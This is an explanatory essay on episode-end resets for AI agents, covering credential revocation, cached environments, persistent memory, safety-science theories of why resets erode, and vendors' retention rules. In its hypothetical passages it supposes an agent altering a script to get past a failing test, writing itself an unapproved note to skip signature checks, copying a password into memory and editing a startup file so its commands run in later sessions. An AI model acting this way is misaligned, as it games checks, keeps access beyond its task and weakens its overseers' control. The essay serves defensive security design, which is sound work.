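# Why teams keep AI agents' access alive after a task ends, and which safeguards hold

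## What a reset at the end of an agent's task has to undo

An AI agent is a software system in which a large language model pursues an objective by choosing actions and calling tools. It runs commands, edits files, queries databases and sends requests to outside services, and nearly all of this requires access that somebody has granted. In an episode-end reset, the systems around the agent withdraw its credentials, destroy the environment it worked in and clear its memory when an episode (one bounded piece of work) ends, so that the next episode starts from scratch. Clawback is the part of the reset that recovers credentials, permissions and other resources, including any that the agent acquired during the episode.

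Resetting an agent after each task is attractive for safety because the agent's past stops mattering. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, describes how much this simplifies a designer's job, since the agent is well behaved if its current instructions are clean and its current tool calls are authorised. Without a reset, the designer also has to reason about everything the agent has accumulated since it was first switched on.

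The idea goes back to *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), which treats advanced AI as a collection of services, each delivering "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". Drexler argued that a system built for such a task gains nothing from preserving itself or gathering resources, however intelligent it is. Because a digital system's memory is physically distinct, engineers can also separate performing a task from learning that builds up over many tasks. An agent that keeps its access from one task to the next is no longer bounded in this sense, even if each task is.

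### An agent that updates dependencies

Most software relies on libraries that outsiders write and maintain, and these are updated frequently, often to close security holes. Suppose a company has an agent that keeps these dependencies up to date. In each weekly run, or episode, the agent checks which libraries have newer versions, changes the version numbers in the company's code, runs the tests, fixes what breaks and proposes the result to a human developer.

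For this work, the agent has a token that lets it change code in the company's shared code repository and a cloud machine for building and testing the software. It also keeps a notes file with entries such as "version 4 of the payment library breaks the invoice tests". All three can outlast the run, each through a different mechanism.

### Credentials

A credential is anything that proves a right of access, such as a password, an API key, a token or a certificate. An API key, about the simplest kind, is a string of characters that a program sends with its requests. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that anyone who has the key can use it, so the service receiving the requests cannot distinguish the intended agent from someone who copied the key. OAuth, a widely used standard that lets a person authorize a program to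 act for them without sharing a password, uses tokens that can carry a list of permitted operations and a lifetime.

Companies often attach such credentials to a service account, which is used by software rather than a person. An employee's departure is a reason to close their accounts, but for a service account somebody has to define which events count as a departure. Surapani and colleagues say these should include the completion of a task, as well as a leaked credential, a cancelled workflow or a change of model.

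Standing access stays valid whether or not a task is under way. If the dependency agent runs for an hour on Mondays but its token works all week, its standing access is in use less than one per cent of the time. Just-in-time access begins when a task needs it and ends when the task does. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposed scheme for governing machine identities, extends this to "zero standing privilege", under which an agent never has a stored credential. The version of just-in-time access in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds approval by a human or another outside party when the access is sensitive.

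Even a just-in-time system has to keep an identity for the agent, because the agent must identify itself before it can ask for access. Surapani and colleagues propose separating this starting identity, which only establishes what the program is, from the authority to act, which the system issues after checking each request. They also distinguish withdrawing an identity from deleting it, so that a retired identity leaves a record of what it did. A full reset therefore removes the agent's authority to act but keeps the audit log.

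Teams can also keep the secret away from the agent by using a credential broker, a service outside the agent's environment that holds the real credential and adds it to approved requests. The dependency agent would send its code change to the broker, which would attach the token and pass the change on. When the episode ends, there is no token on the cloud machine to recover, but someone still has to configure the broker to stop approving the agent's requests.

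### Expiry and revocation

Expiry means that a credential stops working at a time fixed in advance, with no further action by anyone. Revocation means that a person or a program cancels it before that time. Expiry is more reliable because it works even if the cleanup program crashes or everybody forgets about the agent. Its weakness is that the time is fixed before anyone knows when the work will finish. If the dependency agent has a token that lasts an hour and the run takes twenty minutes, the token remains usable for another forty. If the tests are slow and the run takes ninety minutes, the agent loses access before it has finished. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth permissions can't express "until the task is done". Ending access when the episode ends generally requires revocation.

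Under the internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), the program holding a token asks the server that issued it to invalidate it. Other servers can go on accepting the token for a while after that. If the issuing server replies that it is temporarily unavailable, the program must assume that the token still works, and may try again later. A cleanup script that sends one request and exits without reading the reply can therefore leave a working token behind.

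How quickly a cancellation takes effect also depends on the kind of token. Some tokens are references that the receiving service looks up with the issuer at every use, so a cancellation takes effect at the next request. Others are self-contained, and the receiving service checks them without contacting the issuer. Cancelling these immediately requires an extra channel between the issuer and the service. Lodderstedt and colleagues mention short-lived tokens as an alternative, which means relying on expiry.

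An OAuth server can also issue tokens in pairs, with an access token for making requests and a refresh token for obtaining new access tokens. The standard allows the server to cancel an access token and leave the refresh token valid. A reset that cancels only the access token may therefore achieve little, because the agent can use the refresh token to get another.

### The environment

The environment is the real or simulated machine the agent works on, including its files. During a task it accumulates downloaded code, installed packages, altered settings, background processes and sometimes copies of credentials that tools have saved to disk. Destroying the machine removes all of these, while cleaning it requires someone to know what to look for.

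Security engineers use the same measure against human intruders. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue from the US standards agency, includes a control called non-persistence, under which an organisation starts chosen components in a known state and terminates them at the end of a session or at regular intervals. According to the reasoning reproduced by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, some attacks by a skilled adversary will succeed given enough time, so a component should not exist that long. The Aerospace Corporation's *SI-14*, a version of the control for spacecraft, gives the example of memory that automatically overwrites itself with zeros after use.

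Starting from a known state means preparing that state each time. The dependency agent's machine needs the company's code, build tools and a long list of libraries before it can start work. To avoid repeating this setup, the team can use a cached environment, which is a stored copy of a prepared machine or file system that later episodes start from.

What a reset removes depends on when the team made the copy it restores. A copy made after installation but before the agent starts contains only what the team put there, although its libraries go out of date. A copy made after an episode also contains whatever the agent left behind, which might include a script it altered to get past a failing test or a token in a settings file, and the next machine started from that copy inherits it all.

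### Memory

In ordinary use, a language model's parameters do not change between tasks. Information it picks up during a task is held in the text it is processing and is lost with that text unless something saves it. Persistent memory consists of notes, files or records that an agent writes during one task and reads during a later one. The software around the model adds all of these, or a selection found by a search, to the model's input, where they influence its choices along with the new instructions.

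Ding and colleagues write that stored records let an agent avoid repeating work, fit itself to a particular user or body of code, and adapt without retraining. They also describe how these records gradually gain influence over what the agent does. A saved preference can silently determine the settings of a later tool call, and an old summary can outweigh fresh evidence because the search ranks it higher. Text that an attacker plants in one session can take effect long after that session ends.

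Suppose the dependency agent once found that checking a certain library's digital signature took too long, and wrote the note "skip the signature check for this library". The note was a shortcut in that episode, but the agent reads it as standard practice in every later one, though no one at the company ever approved it as a rule.

Clearing an agent's memory means deleting its notes and any summaries or search index the software has made from them, because the content survives in those too. Memory can also hold credentials. An agent that copied a database password into its notes still has the password after the company has destroyed the machine and revoked the repository token.

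### What a full reset would do, and how it fails

For the dependency agent, a full reset would come to this:

| What the agent holds | What the reset does | What the next episode must do again |
|---|---|---|
| Token to change code | Revokes it, along with any refresh token and any further credentials the agent derived from it | Obtain a new token, after someone or something decides what it may cover |
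| Cloud machine | Stops its processes, then deletes the machine, its disks and any copy made during or after the run | Start a machine, download the code, install the tools and libraries |
| Notes file | Deletes it, along with summaries and indexes made from it | Rediscover which upgrades break which tests |

The right-hand column shows the burden the reset imposes every week. A reset can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

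An agent's access can stay active after a task without anyone deciding to keep it. A developer creates the token by hand on a settings page, gives it no end date and pastes it into the agent's configuration. The software has no step that runs when the task ends, so nothing switches the access off.

A team may have a reset in place but skip or relax it. For example, after a run fails halfway through, the team extends the token's lifetime from an hour to ninety days. Or someone exempts the cloud machine from deletion during a busy week and never removes the exemption. The reset may still appear in the design documents and may still run for other agents.

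**The cleanup reports success but leaves some of the agent's authority in place.** Zhu and Wang (2026) analyse this case in detail in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*. One task can create subtasks on other machines, queue entries, scheduled jobs and further credentials. An operator may see that the agent's task endpoint has acknowledged a cancellation, its process has exited and its token no longer works, while a queue still holds an earlier message that a remote worker will act on. For example, the dependency agent might have asked the company's build system to merge its change once the overnight tests pass. If the build system merges the change under its own account, revoking the agent's token in the evening does not stop the merge at two in the morning.

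A reset should not remove everything the agent touched. Zhu and Wang note that a worker may serve another job with a valid authorisation of its own, and shutting it down would break that job. Their protocol tracks which authorisation each piece of remaining work depends on. It reports that the authority has ended, that it has not, or that the evidence is inconclusive, and it never counts a timeout as success.

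If a token is found still working six months after an agent's last run, there may have been no reset, someone may have switched it off, or it may have missed the token. If there was no reset, somebody has to write one. If people keep switching it off, a better one may not help much unless it also gets in their way less. A reset that misses things needs a fuller list of what to look for.

### Four pressures against the reset

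Efficiency is the pressure to save machine time and money. It mostly affects the environment, because downloading and installing happen there, and teams usually respond by caching the environment.

Teams leave access in place for developers' convenience, because narrowing it for each task takes time and patience. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a token that can only read a single repository. Such a token would have prevented the attack under discussion, but the user's next task is to fix a failing build, which requires writing code, and the one after that may involve another repository. It is easier to issue one broad token and leave it in place. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures can also lead staff to bypass the controls by setting up agents that the organisation has no record of, and they recommend making the approved route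 the easier one.

The work itself creates pressure for task continuity, because some jobs do not fit in one episode and others go better with knowledge of earlier ones. A large upgrade may take the dependency agent three weeks of partial changes. If the reset clears the notes each Monday, the agent loses part of what it needs to finish.

Re-provisioning means deciding, approving and issuing access again, and a faster machine does not reduce that work. Security researchers have held since the 1970s that each task should get only the permissions it needs. But according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), enterprises settled for giving permissions to job roles because no one could re-provision a person for every task. The paper argues that agents remove this obstacle because their tasks arrive as text, from which software can work out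 the necessary permissions when the task is assigned. That would remove much of the work of deciding, but an agent that discovers halfway through an upgrade that it needs a second repository would still have to stop and ask.

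## Models of why a reset is gradually given up

A reset takes time away from the work and reduces the harm that a leftover credential can do. For one agent over one day, the two sides are:

cost of resetting = (episodes per day) × (set-up time) × (value of the time lost)

saving from resetting = (reduction in exposure) × (chance of misuse) × (loss)

Exposure is the share of the day during which the agent has a valid token. The chance of misuse is the probability that someone would misuse the token on a given day if it were valid around the clock. The loss is what one misuse would cost the company. A team that cared only about these quantities would keep the reset as long as the saving exceeded the cost.

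### A busy agent and an idle one

Suppose the dependency agent becomes popular and, instead of running once a week, handles 40 requests a day, one after another, each taking 20 minutes. Setting up its machine takes 13 minutes from scratch, the time one user reported in *How to properly utilize Codex VM cache*, a post on OpenAI's forum, and one minute from a cached environment. The other numbers and the results that follow from them are illustrative.

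| Minutes per day | 40 episodes a day | One episode a day |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up from scratch | 520 | 13 |
| Set-up from a cached environment | 40 | 1 |
| Time saved by caching | 480 | 12 |
| Standing token is valid for | 1,440 | 1,440 |
| Token that lives only during the work is valid for | 800 | 20 |
| Exposure removed by the reset | 640 | 1,420 |

Resets take the most time for the busiest agents and reduce their exposed time the least. Caching saves the busy agent's team eight hours of set-up a day. It also lets the agent handle more requests, because without caching each episode takes 33 minutes and only 43 fit into a day. Resets remove only 44 per cent of the busy agent's exposure, compared with 99 per cent for the agent that runs once a day.

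Suppose a minute of set-up costs 50 cents and a misused token costs the company $1 million. Rebuilding the busy agent's machine every time costs $260 a day, which is worth paying if standing access would otherwise lead to such a loss more than about once in five years. For the agent that runs once a day, the reset is worth its cost even if the loss would happen only once in 400 years. Starting the busy agent from a cached environment cuts its daily cost to $20 and moves the threshold to about once in 60 years. Faster set-up can therefore make a reset that looks wasteful clearly worthwhile.

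This model depends on several assumptions: the chance of misuse rises in proportion to the minutes a token is valid, the loss is the same however long a thief has the token, and the value of a minute depends on whether a developer is waiting or only a machine is running. It also depends on the agent needing no token during set-up, which is doubtful because the agent's machine has to download the company's code. If the same token covered a 13-minute set-up, it would be valid for 1,320 minutes a day, and the reset would remove almost no exposure.

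Counting exposed minutes also undervalues the reset against some intruders. The 800 minutes are the right measure for an intruder who has ongoing access to the company's systems and can steal each new token as it appears. But if someone finds a single token in an old log file, that token expires within 20 minutes, however many episodes the agent runs, whereas a standing token works until somebody notices.

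The comparison also treats the reset as a single step, although rebuilding the machine takes most of the time and withdrawing the token is what reduces exposure. A team can save that time by starting every episode from a copy of the machine made before the agent begins work, and still withdraw the token at the end of each episode to avoid standing access.

### Renewal without a question

Automatic renewal can undo the protection that expiry gives. Suppose the agent's token lasts one hour and a small program requests a new one shortly before each expires. Over 90 days the program obtains about 24 × 90 = 2,160 tokens, and the agent has unbroken access. If the agent still worked only its original hour every Monday, it would need access for about 13 of the 2,160 hours. An auditor who checked only token lifetimes would find one hour, which would satisfy a fairly strict policy.

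The short lifetime still gives some protection, because a copied access token stops working within the hour. It does little against a thief who copies the refresh token or takes over the machine where the renewal program runs.

Teams have a good reason to renew tokens, because a 90-minute run outlasts a one-hour token. Short expiry limits access only if each renewal depends on whether the task still needs it. The server that issues tokens could, for example, check the scheduler's list of open episodes. An hour into the run, the episode is still open, so the server renews the token. At two hours, the episode has ended and the server refuses. The agent's access has then outlasted its work by 30 minutes, and under this rule it can never outlast the work by more than one token's lifetime. The rule also needs an overall time limit, because a run that hangs may stay on the list indefinitely.

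This check can also interrupt work. If the scheduler wrongly marks a run as finished, the agent loses access partway through, and the quickest fix is to make renewal unconditional. Each token still expires after an hour, but the agent's total access no longer has a time limit. The arithmetic doesn't show when a team will make this change or why nobody reverses it later, but research on workplace security and industrial accidents offers some explanations.

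### The compliance budget

The cost comparison treats the company as a single decision-maker, but the developer waits for the set-up while the company bears most of the loss from a stolen token. *The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large commercial organisations about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended mainly on the costs and benefits they experienced or expected for themselves and those they perceived for the organisation. The paper proposes that managers understand and manage compliance like a financial budget.

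*"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) defines the budget more clearly, as the limited time and effort that employees will give to anything other than their main task. *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of lecture slides by Sasse, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that the burden accumulates across tasks. It includes delay and the effort of restarting interrupted work.

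For agents, this means a team may give up a reset even if the reset itself has not changed. If the company introduces longer passwords and a new approval form in the same month, the reset may be the easiest of the three burdens to drop. Developers could be more likely to drop a two-minute rebuild they have to watch than a 13-minute rebuild that runs at night. Deadlines should also make skipping more likely, since Kirlappos and colleagues found that non-compliance becomes more attractive as the main task becomes more urgent. Removing an unrelated security chore should lead developers to skip the reset less often.

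The theory applies less to a reset that runs automatically with nobody waiting, because it doesn't test anyone's patience. Teams will probably keep such a reset unless it breaks something. The original evidence is also a weak basis for predictions about software teams. The 17 interviews can show which considerations people weigh, but not how many minutes of set-up a developer will tolerate.

### Drift towards the safety boundary

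In *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen looks at whole organisations. He pictures the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The company fails economically beyond one of them, and the workload becomes unacceptable beyond another. The third is the limit of functionally acceptable performance, and crossing it can cause an accident.

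People constantly make small changes to how they work within this space, because no instruction covers every local circumstance. Rasmussen compares these variations to the random motion of molecules in a gas. Because management pushes for lower cost and workers find ways to save effort, the variations add up to a drift away from the economic and workload boundaries and towards the safety boundary.

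Extra layers of protection do not necessarily stop the drift. When several defences guard against the same accident, breaching one has no immediate visible effect, so people may not notice the breach. Each person's safety margin then depends on what others have done to the remaining defences. Rasmussen's example is a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in Belgium. Earlier decisions about added equipment, excess cargo, passenger numbers, berths and schedules had each made sense to the department concerned, but nobody in daily operations could see how they combined.

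Something similar could happen to the dependency agent. The team that manages access extends the lifetime of the agent's token to 90 days, reasoning that the cloud machine is deleted after every run. The team that manages machines starts saving them after each run, reasoning that any token left on the disk will soon expire. Each team has relied on a defence that the other has just removed, so the company now stores copies of a working token.

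If Rasmussen is right, several teams should relax the rules in small steps, mostly in ways that reduce effort. Tightening one rule may also lead teams to compensate elsewhere. Rasmussen argues that people adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up, as a team would if it responded to one-hour tokens by renewing them automatically. Safety campaigns counter this tendency, but only while they last. Rasmussen prefers to make the boundary visible. For agents, this could mean showing both teams every token that is still valid after its episode has ended.

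### Normalisation of deviance

Drift explains why people take small steps towards danger, but not why they come to consider their new position safe. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), a book first published in 1996 about the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had been eroding the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters for years, and NASA had kept flying. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan found in the archives that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it, although she had expected to find managers breaking the rules.

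In this account, people who repeatedly see a departure from the expected standard without a disaster come to treat it as normal. *System Effects*, a later chapter by Vaughan that also covers the 2003 loss of the shuttle Columbia, describes how the warnings looked at the time. A flight with damage would be followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage exceeded the accepted limits, but in circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to happen again. Other damage occurred so often that it seemed a normal part of how the shuttle worked. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the next flight would be safe, and the first decision to fly became a precedent for later ones.

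This continued because schedules and budgets left no time or money to study ambiguous problems thoroughly, although NASA did stop flights for obvious dangers such as a cracked fuel duct. It also continued because the senior reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, so the formal review mostly confirmed what the engineers already believed.

For an agent, the process might start with a run that fails on a Friday. The team leaves the token active over the weekend and nothing bad happens. The team cites that exemption to justify the next one, and a year later new developers are copying a standard configuration file that contains a 90-day token. If a security reviewer asks, the team can truthfully report a year without incidents. This is weak evidence, since the team might not have noticed if someone else had used the token.

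Vaughan's account implies that exemptions will become longer and easier to obtain after each uneventful period, and that staff will describe them openly as ordinary practice. Under the compliance budget, by contrast, a developer can know that skipping the reset is a violation. A reset that causes a visible outage will probably get attention quickly, while a forgotten token that causes no trouble stays in place.

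NASA's history after the 1986 Challenger accident suggests that a restored reset may not last. The agency hired more safety staff but cut them when budgets tightened, and its local safety offices were still funded by the activities they oversaw. A company that reinstates a reset after an incident could lose it again if the team that loses time to the reset can also switch it off.

### Can these theories be wrong?

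Rasmussen drew on court reports about disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl, and Vaughan studied the loss of two space shuttles. A researcher who starts from a disaster will nearly always find earlier decisions that saved money or departed from a standard, but organisations make such decisions constantly, including where no accident follows. Rasmussen also claims that if one root cause had been avoided, another would very likely have triggered the accident later, which is hard to refute. Vaughan acknowledges part of this problem, noting that hindsight after Columbia draws attention to the failures of NASA's reforms and away from the mistakes they prevented.

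Rae, Provan and Aboelssaad (2020), in *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, extend the criticism to the whole field. They argue that safety theorists seldom turn their ideas into testable models, and that a single accident can be interpreted in too many ways to correct a theory. Following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, they hold that a theory should make new predictions, some of which should come true. An obvious prediction that rival theories also make does little to support a theory.

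By that standard, finding a leftover token that still works supports none of the three theories, because all of them predict it. The cost comparison predicts it too, and there may never have been a reset to give up. The objection therefore holds for evidence from incidents. It is less persuasive against the theories themselves, because they make different predictions about ordinary work, which Rae and colleagues want researchers to study.

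Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, show how to derive a prediction from part of Vaughan's account. They define a near-miss as an event in which chance helped to avert a failure, and argue that organisations learn less easily from near-misses than from obvious failures. If people judge near-misses as successes, engineers who learn that a leftover token went unused for a year should be more willing to extend it than engineers who know only that it exists. An experimenter could test this without waiting for an accident.

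Agent resets also suit such tests better than ferries do, because many teams keep their settings in files with a dated history of every change. A researcher could follow each extension and exemption from the day the reset was introduced, including in companies that never had an incident. These observations would count against the explanations:

| Explanation | What would count against it |
|---|---|
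| Cost comparison | Teams that cut set-up from 13 minutes to one skip resets as often as before, or busy agents keep their resets as reliably as idle ones |
| Compliance budget | Adding or removing other security chores makes no difference to how often developers skip the reset, and neither do deadlines |
| Drift | Without any incident or campaign, teams tighten their settings as often as they loosen them, or most resets end through one deliberate decision |
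| Normalisation of deviance | A long quiet period makes the next exemption no more likely, or the people who renew exemptions still describe them as dangerous |

*Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes problems with measuring drift in software. Many useful signals are shares of a whole, and ordinary methods for detecting anomalies can confuse a safe trade-off between the parts with a build-up of risk. If clean-up falls from ten per cent of an agent's running time to five, the team may have dropped a step, or the tasks may have become longer. Software also changes so quickly that a monitoring scheme can be out of date before the rare failure it was meant to catch occurs. A researcher would therefore have to count specific events, such as a token outliving its episode, and check that the team had not changed its definition of an episode.

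## What agent platforms keep between sessions

When a company rents its agent from a platform, the vendor makes many of the decisions about the reset, including whether a new session starts on a clean machine, how long stored copies last and whether customers can delete them. Vendors' documentation is good evidence of these defaults and often of the reasons for them, but not of how customers use the settings.

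A stored copy of a machine can contain prepared state, agent-made state or both. Prepared state is whatever an operator (the vendor or the customer's own team) put on the machine before the agent began its task, such as programming tools and libraries. Agent-made state is whatever the agent changed, installed or acquired while it worked. A team can tell them apart by deleting the copy and rerunning the set-up script, which restores only the prepared state, perhaps with newer library versions. A team that caches only prepared state can therefore still reset the machine.

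### Copies made before the agent starts

Cloud sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run on Anthropic's machines. According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, as of July 2026 each session gets a fresh virtual machine and a new copy of the customer's code. The customer can supply a set-up script that installs whatever the project needs. After the script first runs, Anthropic takes a snapshot of the file system, and later sessions start from that snapshot and skip the script. Anthropic rebuilds the snapshot after roughly seven days, or earlier if the customer changes the script or the list of network hosts that sessions may contact.

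Later sessions keep the files that the script wrote but not its running processes, so if the script started a database, each session has to start it again. Packages that the agent installs during a session do not carry over either, because Anthropic makes the copy before the agent launches.

Anthropic says it uses the snapshot to make start-up fast. The cache builds only if the set-up script finishes within about five minutes, so a team with a 13-minute set-up would have to move part of it into a step that runs in every session.

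An agent can still affect later sessions through the code repository, which can contain a settings file listing commands that run whenever a session starts. If the agent edits that file and a developer accepts the change, the new commands run in every later session, even if Anthropic completely replaces the machine. The main protection is the developer's review of the change.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works in containers, which are a lighter kind of isolated environment. As of June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Codex Manual*, Codex caches a container's state for up to 12 hours to speed up new tasks and follow-ups. To create the cache, Codex copies the main version of the code, runs the set-up script and stores the result. When a later task starts from the stored container, Codex switches to the version of the code the task needs and can run a maintenance script to update the libraries.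 On Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to an environment shares its cache.

The coding tool Cursor introduced a similar feature, called Builds, on 13 August 2026. According to Cursor's *Cloud Agent Builds*, the platform starts from a base image, copies in the code, runs an install command and saves the disk. New agents start from the latest successful Build, and a failed Build never replaces it. Cursor also pre-warms machines, which means it keeps copies ready before anyone asks for them, although they sit idle until then. A pre-warmed machine contains only prepared state until an agent uses it.

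In October 2026, Cursor's *Cloud Environment Setup* recommended letting an agent install the dependencies, check that the code runs and create the first Build. The team can rerun the resulting install script, but somebody should read it first, because the agent's choices will affect every session that starts from the Build.

A short cache lifetime adds little set-up time for a busy agent. If the dependency agent handles 40 requests a day and the cache lasts 12 hours, about two requests need the full 13-minute set-up and the rest need one minute. That takes 2 × 13 + 38 × 1 = 64 minutes a day, compared with 520 without a cache. Extending the lifetime to a week saves only about another 22 minutes a day. The agent that runs every Monday gains nothing from a 12-hour cache, and its seven-day copy is due for rebuilding by the next run.

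### Workspaces that keep the agent's own changes

OpenAI's Agents API lets developers run agents inside their own products. As of October 2026, OpenAI gives each session a separate workspace in a sandbox, an isolated machine on OpenAI's servers. The agent's files persist between turns of the conversation. A connected sandbox also continues to receive keep-alives between turns, signals that stop the platform from treating an idle machine as abandoned. OpenAI can delete the sandbox after an hour without activity or keep-alives, and customers cannot change this timeout.

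The hour therefore starts at the last keep-alive, which may come well after the agent's last useful action. OpenAI tells customers to delete the session when they have finished. The delete request can fail while set-up or execution is still ending, and the customer's program should then wait and retry. As with token revocation, a cleanup script that sends one request and exits may leave the sandbox running. Closing the connection that reports the agent's progress does not cancel the task.

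A new session can reuse a saved template, but the template contains only settings, not files from an earlier workspace. OpenAI also offers pre-warming, which lets a customer prepare a sandbox before creating the session. The agent's changes accumulate if a team keeps one session open for months of weekly updates, but opening a new session for each task and deleting it afterwards resets the environment.

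As of September 2026, Cursor keeps snapshots of the virtual machine's disk for much longer, according to its *Secrets & Network*. The snapshots let agents start or resume without copying the code and running the set-up again. A snapshot expires after 90 days without use, so an agent that starts or resumes from the same one every week would keep it indefinitely. Customers can delete the record of a conversation but can't delete a snapshot on demand, so if a snapshot contains a working token, the team has to revoke the token.

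The Codex desktop app keeps agents' work on the developer's own computer. Each conversation can have a worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files. The app keeps the 15 most recent worktrees by default, a limit OpenAI attributes to the disk space they use. Before deleting a worktree, the app saves a snapshot of the work, which it offers to restore if the developer reopens the conversation.

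Google Cloud can save an entire running sandbox. Its *Save and restore Agent Sandbox on GKE environments with Pod snapshots* lists reasons for doing so, including faster start-up and pausing long jobs without losing progress. A saved sandbox can preserve the conversation history and intermediate calculations, and customers can start several new sandboxes from it. If the sandbox is saved after an agent has worked in it, all the new sandboxes would include that agent's changes. Either an operator or the program inside the sandbox can trigger the save. The company's *Manage snapshots* covers a separate agent service, in which customers can give each snapshot a fixed lifetime, such as the one hour used in the example.

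Vendors emphasize continuity more when explaining these longer-lived workspaces than when explaining set-up caches. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would acquire Ona, a company that runs agents in cloud environments, because Codex's most valuable work was taking hours or days and should continue beyond the first session. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI acquires AI agent orchestration startup Ona* (2026) points out that an agent on a developer's workstation stops when the developer switches the machine off.

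Yet Ona itself advises customers to create a new environment for every task and discard it when the agent has proposed its change. The two positions are compatible if the environment lasts as long as the task, even for several days, and is then deleted. Even a long task doesn't require anything to be kept after it ends. This approach is harder to apply to work with no natural end, such as keeping dependencies up to date. Somebody has to divide that work into separate tasks and decide what each one may keep from the one before.

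A user in the forum thread *Update Cursor Cloud Agent snapshot* wanted the stored environment to update automatically whenever the project's dependencies changed. The user believed someone had to rerun the install script, make a new snapshot and enter its identifier in the settings. The user asked whether an undocumented setting, "agentCanUpdateSnapshot", offered another way. If an agent could replace the shared snapshot with its own disk, every later agent would start with that agent's changes. Scheduled Builds meet the same need by rerunning the install command.

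The retention rules differ widely, even between products from one vendor:

| Product and date of the rule | What the stored copy contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code cloud sessions, July 2026 | Files present after the set-up script | Roughly seven days |
| Codex cloud, June 2026 | Container after the set-up script | Up to 12 hours |
| Codex app, June 2026 | Project files as the agent left them | The 15 most recent worktrees, with snapshots of deleted ones |
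| Cursor snapshots, September 2026 | Disk of the virtual machine | 90 days after the last use |
| Agents API, October 2026 | The session's live workspace | Until the customer deletes the session, or at least an hour after activity and keep-alives stop |

### How much time preparation saves on its own

OpenAI reported in *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (September 2025) that caching containers had cut the median completion time for new tasks and follow-ups by 90 per cent. The figure combines new tasks, which can start in a container that no agent has used, with follow-ups, which may return to one where the agent has already worked. It therefore doesn't show how much time was saved by keeping the state from an agent's earlier work.

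Caching a container does not make the model write code faster. If completion time covers the whole task, set-up must have taken about nine-tenths of a typical task's time before caching.

*How to properly utilize Codex VM cache* describes such a case. A developer reported that tasks that changed a few lines still took 15 minutes with the new caching, including 13 minutes of set-up. The set-up included installing a programming language and building a file that a code-checking tool needs, which alone could take five to ten minutes. A copy made before the agent started could contain all of this. If it removed the whole 13 minutes, the task would take two minutes, a saving of 87 per cent. One complaint cannot show how common such projects are, but for this one the saving from prepared state alone could come close to OpenAI's figure.

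Cursor's measurements separate the two better, because the platform saves a Build before any agent runs. Cursor reports that with Builds, its own environments boot ten times faster and the model begins its output three times sooner. If the faster boot accounts for the whole improvement, and *b* is the share of the original wait spent booting, then 1 − 0.9*b* = 1/3, so *b* ≈ 0.74. Booting would have fallen from 74 per cent of the original wait to about 7 per cent, and keeping the agent's machine running between tasks could remove only that remaining 7 per cent.

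Other vendors also report faster start-up. GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent starts 20% faster with Actions custom images* (2026) reports that a prebuilt environment made start-up more than 20 per cent faster, on top of a 50 per cent improvement the month before. Ona says that optimised environments start in one to three minutes and unoptimised ones in ten minutes or more, and describes prebuilt snapshots as the biggest improvement for agents.

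These companies are all describing their own products, and none explains its measurements in detail. None compares the same tasks started from a copy made before an agent's work and from one made after it, a comparison that would settle the question. Still, going by their figures, prepared state seems to remove most of the wait for a machine. At least one vendor still fully resets the environment. Ellipsis' *Sandboxes* describes a platform that creates a machine for each session and destroys it when the session finishes.

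Saving start-up time is therefore a weak reason to keep an agent's disk. The stronger reason is to preserve the work on it, such as a half-finished upgrade or the results of a long calculation, but a team can often save that work separately. The Agents API, for example, publishes files from a designated output folder when a turn completes, and customers can download them after the sandbox has gone. The dependency agent could save its unfinished changes to a repository branch, where a developer can inspect them, and continue from that branch on a clean machine. Whether the agent should also keep notes about what it learned is a question about persistent memory.

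### When a snapshot carries a credential forward

A later session can use a credential from a snapshot if the credential was in the part of the machine that the platform copied and still works. This can happen even if the platform takes the snapshot before the agent starts work, because setting up the machine often requires a credential, for instance to download a company's private libraries.

Codex divides each task into a set-up phase and a phase in which the agent works. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026 Codex makes values that the customer stores as "secrets" available during set-up and removes them before the agent starts. Ordinary environment variables, which are named values that programs on the machine can read, remain available throughout the task.

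This protects the secret only if the set-up script does not save it elsewhere. OpenAI tells customers that they can keep an ordinary variable after the script ends by writing it to a file that the command line reads at start-up. If a script wrote a secret to that file, the secret would probably enter the cached container with the rest of the disk. The agent, and agents working for colleagues who share the cache, could then read it for up to 12 hours. This follows from the order of the steps, but no one has reported such a leak.

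Some developers have a reason to bypass the protection. In the thread *Codex best practices for persistent secrets*, a developer who had no objection to the safeguard in principle explained that their program calls outside language models and needs API keys whenever it runs, but Codex clears secrets after set-up. The developer considered putting the keys in ordinary environment variables or having the set-up script copy them from the secrets into the environment. Either would have given the agent access to the keys.

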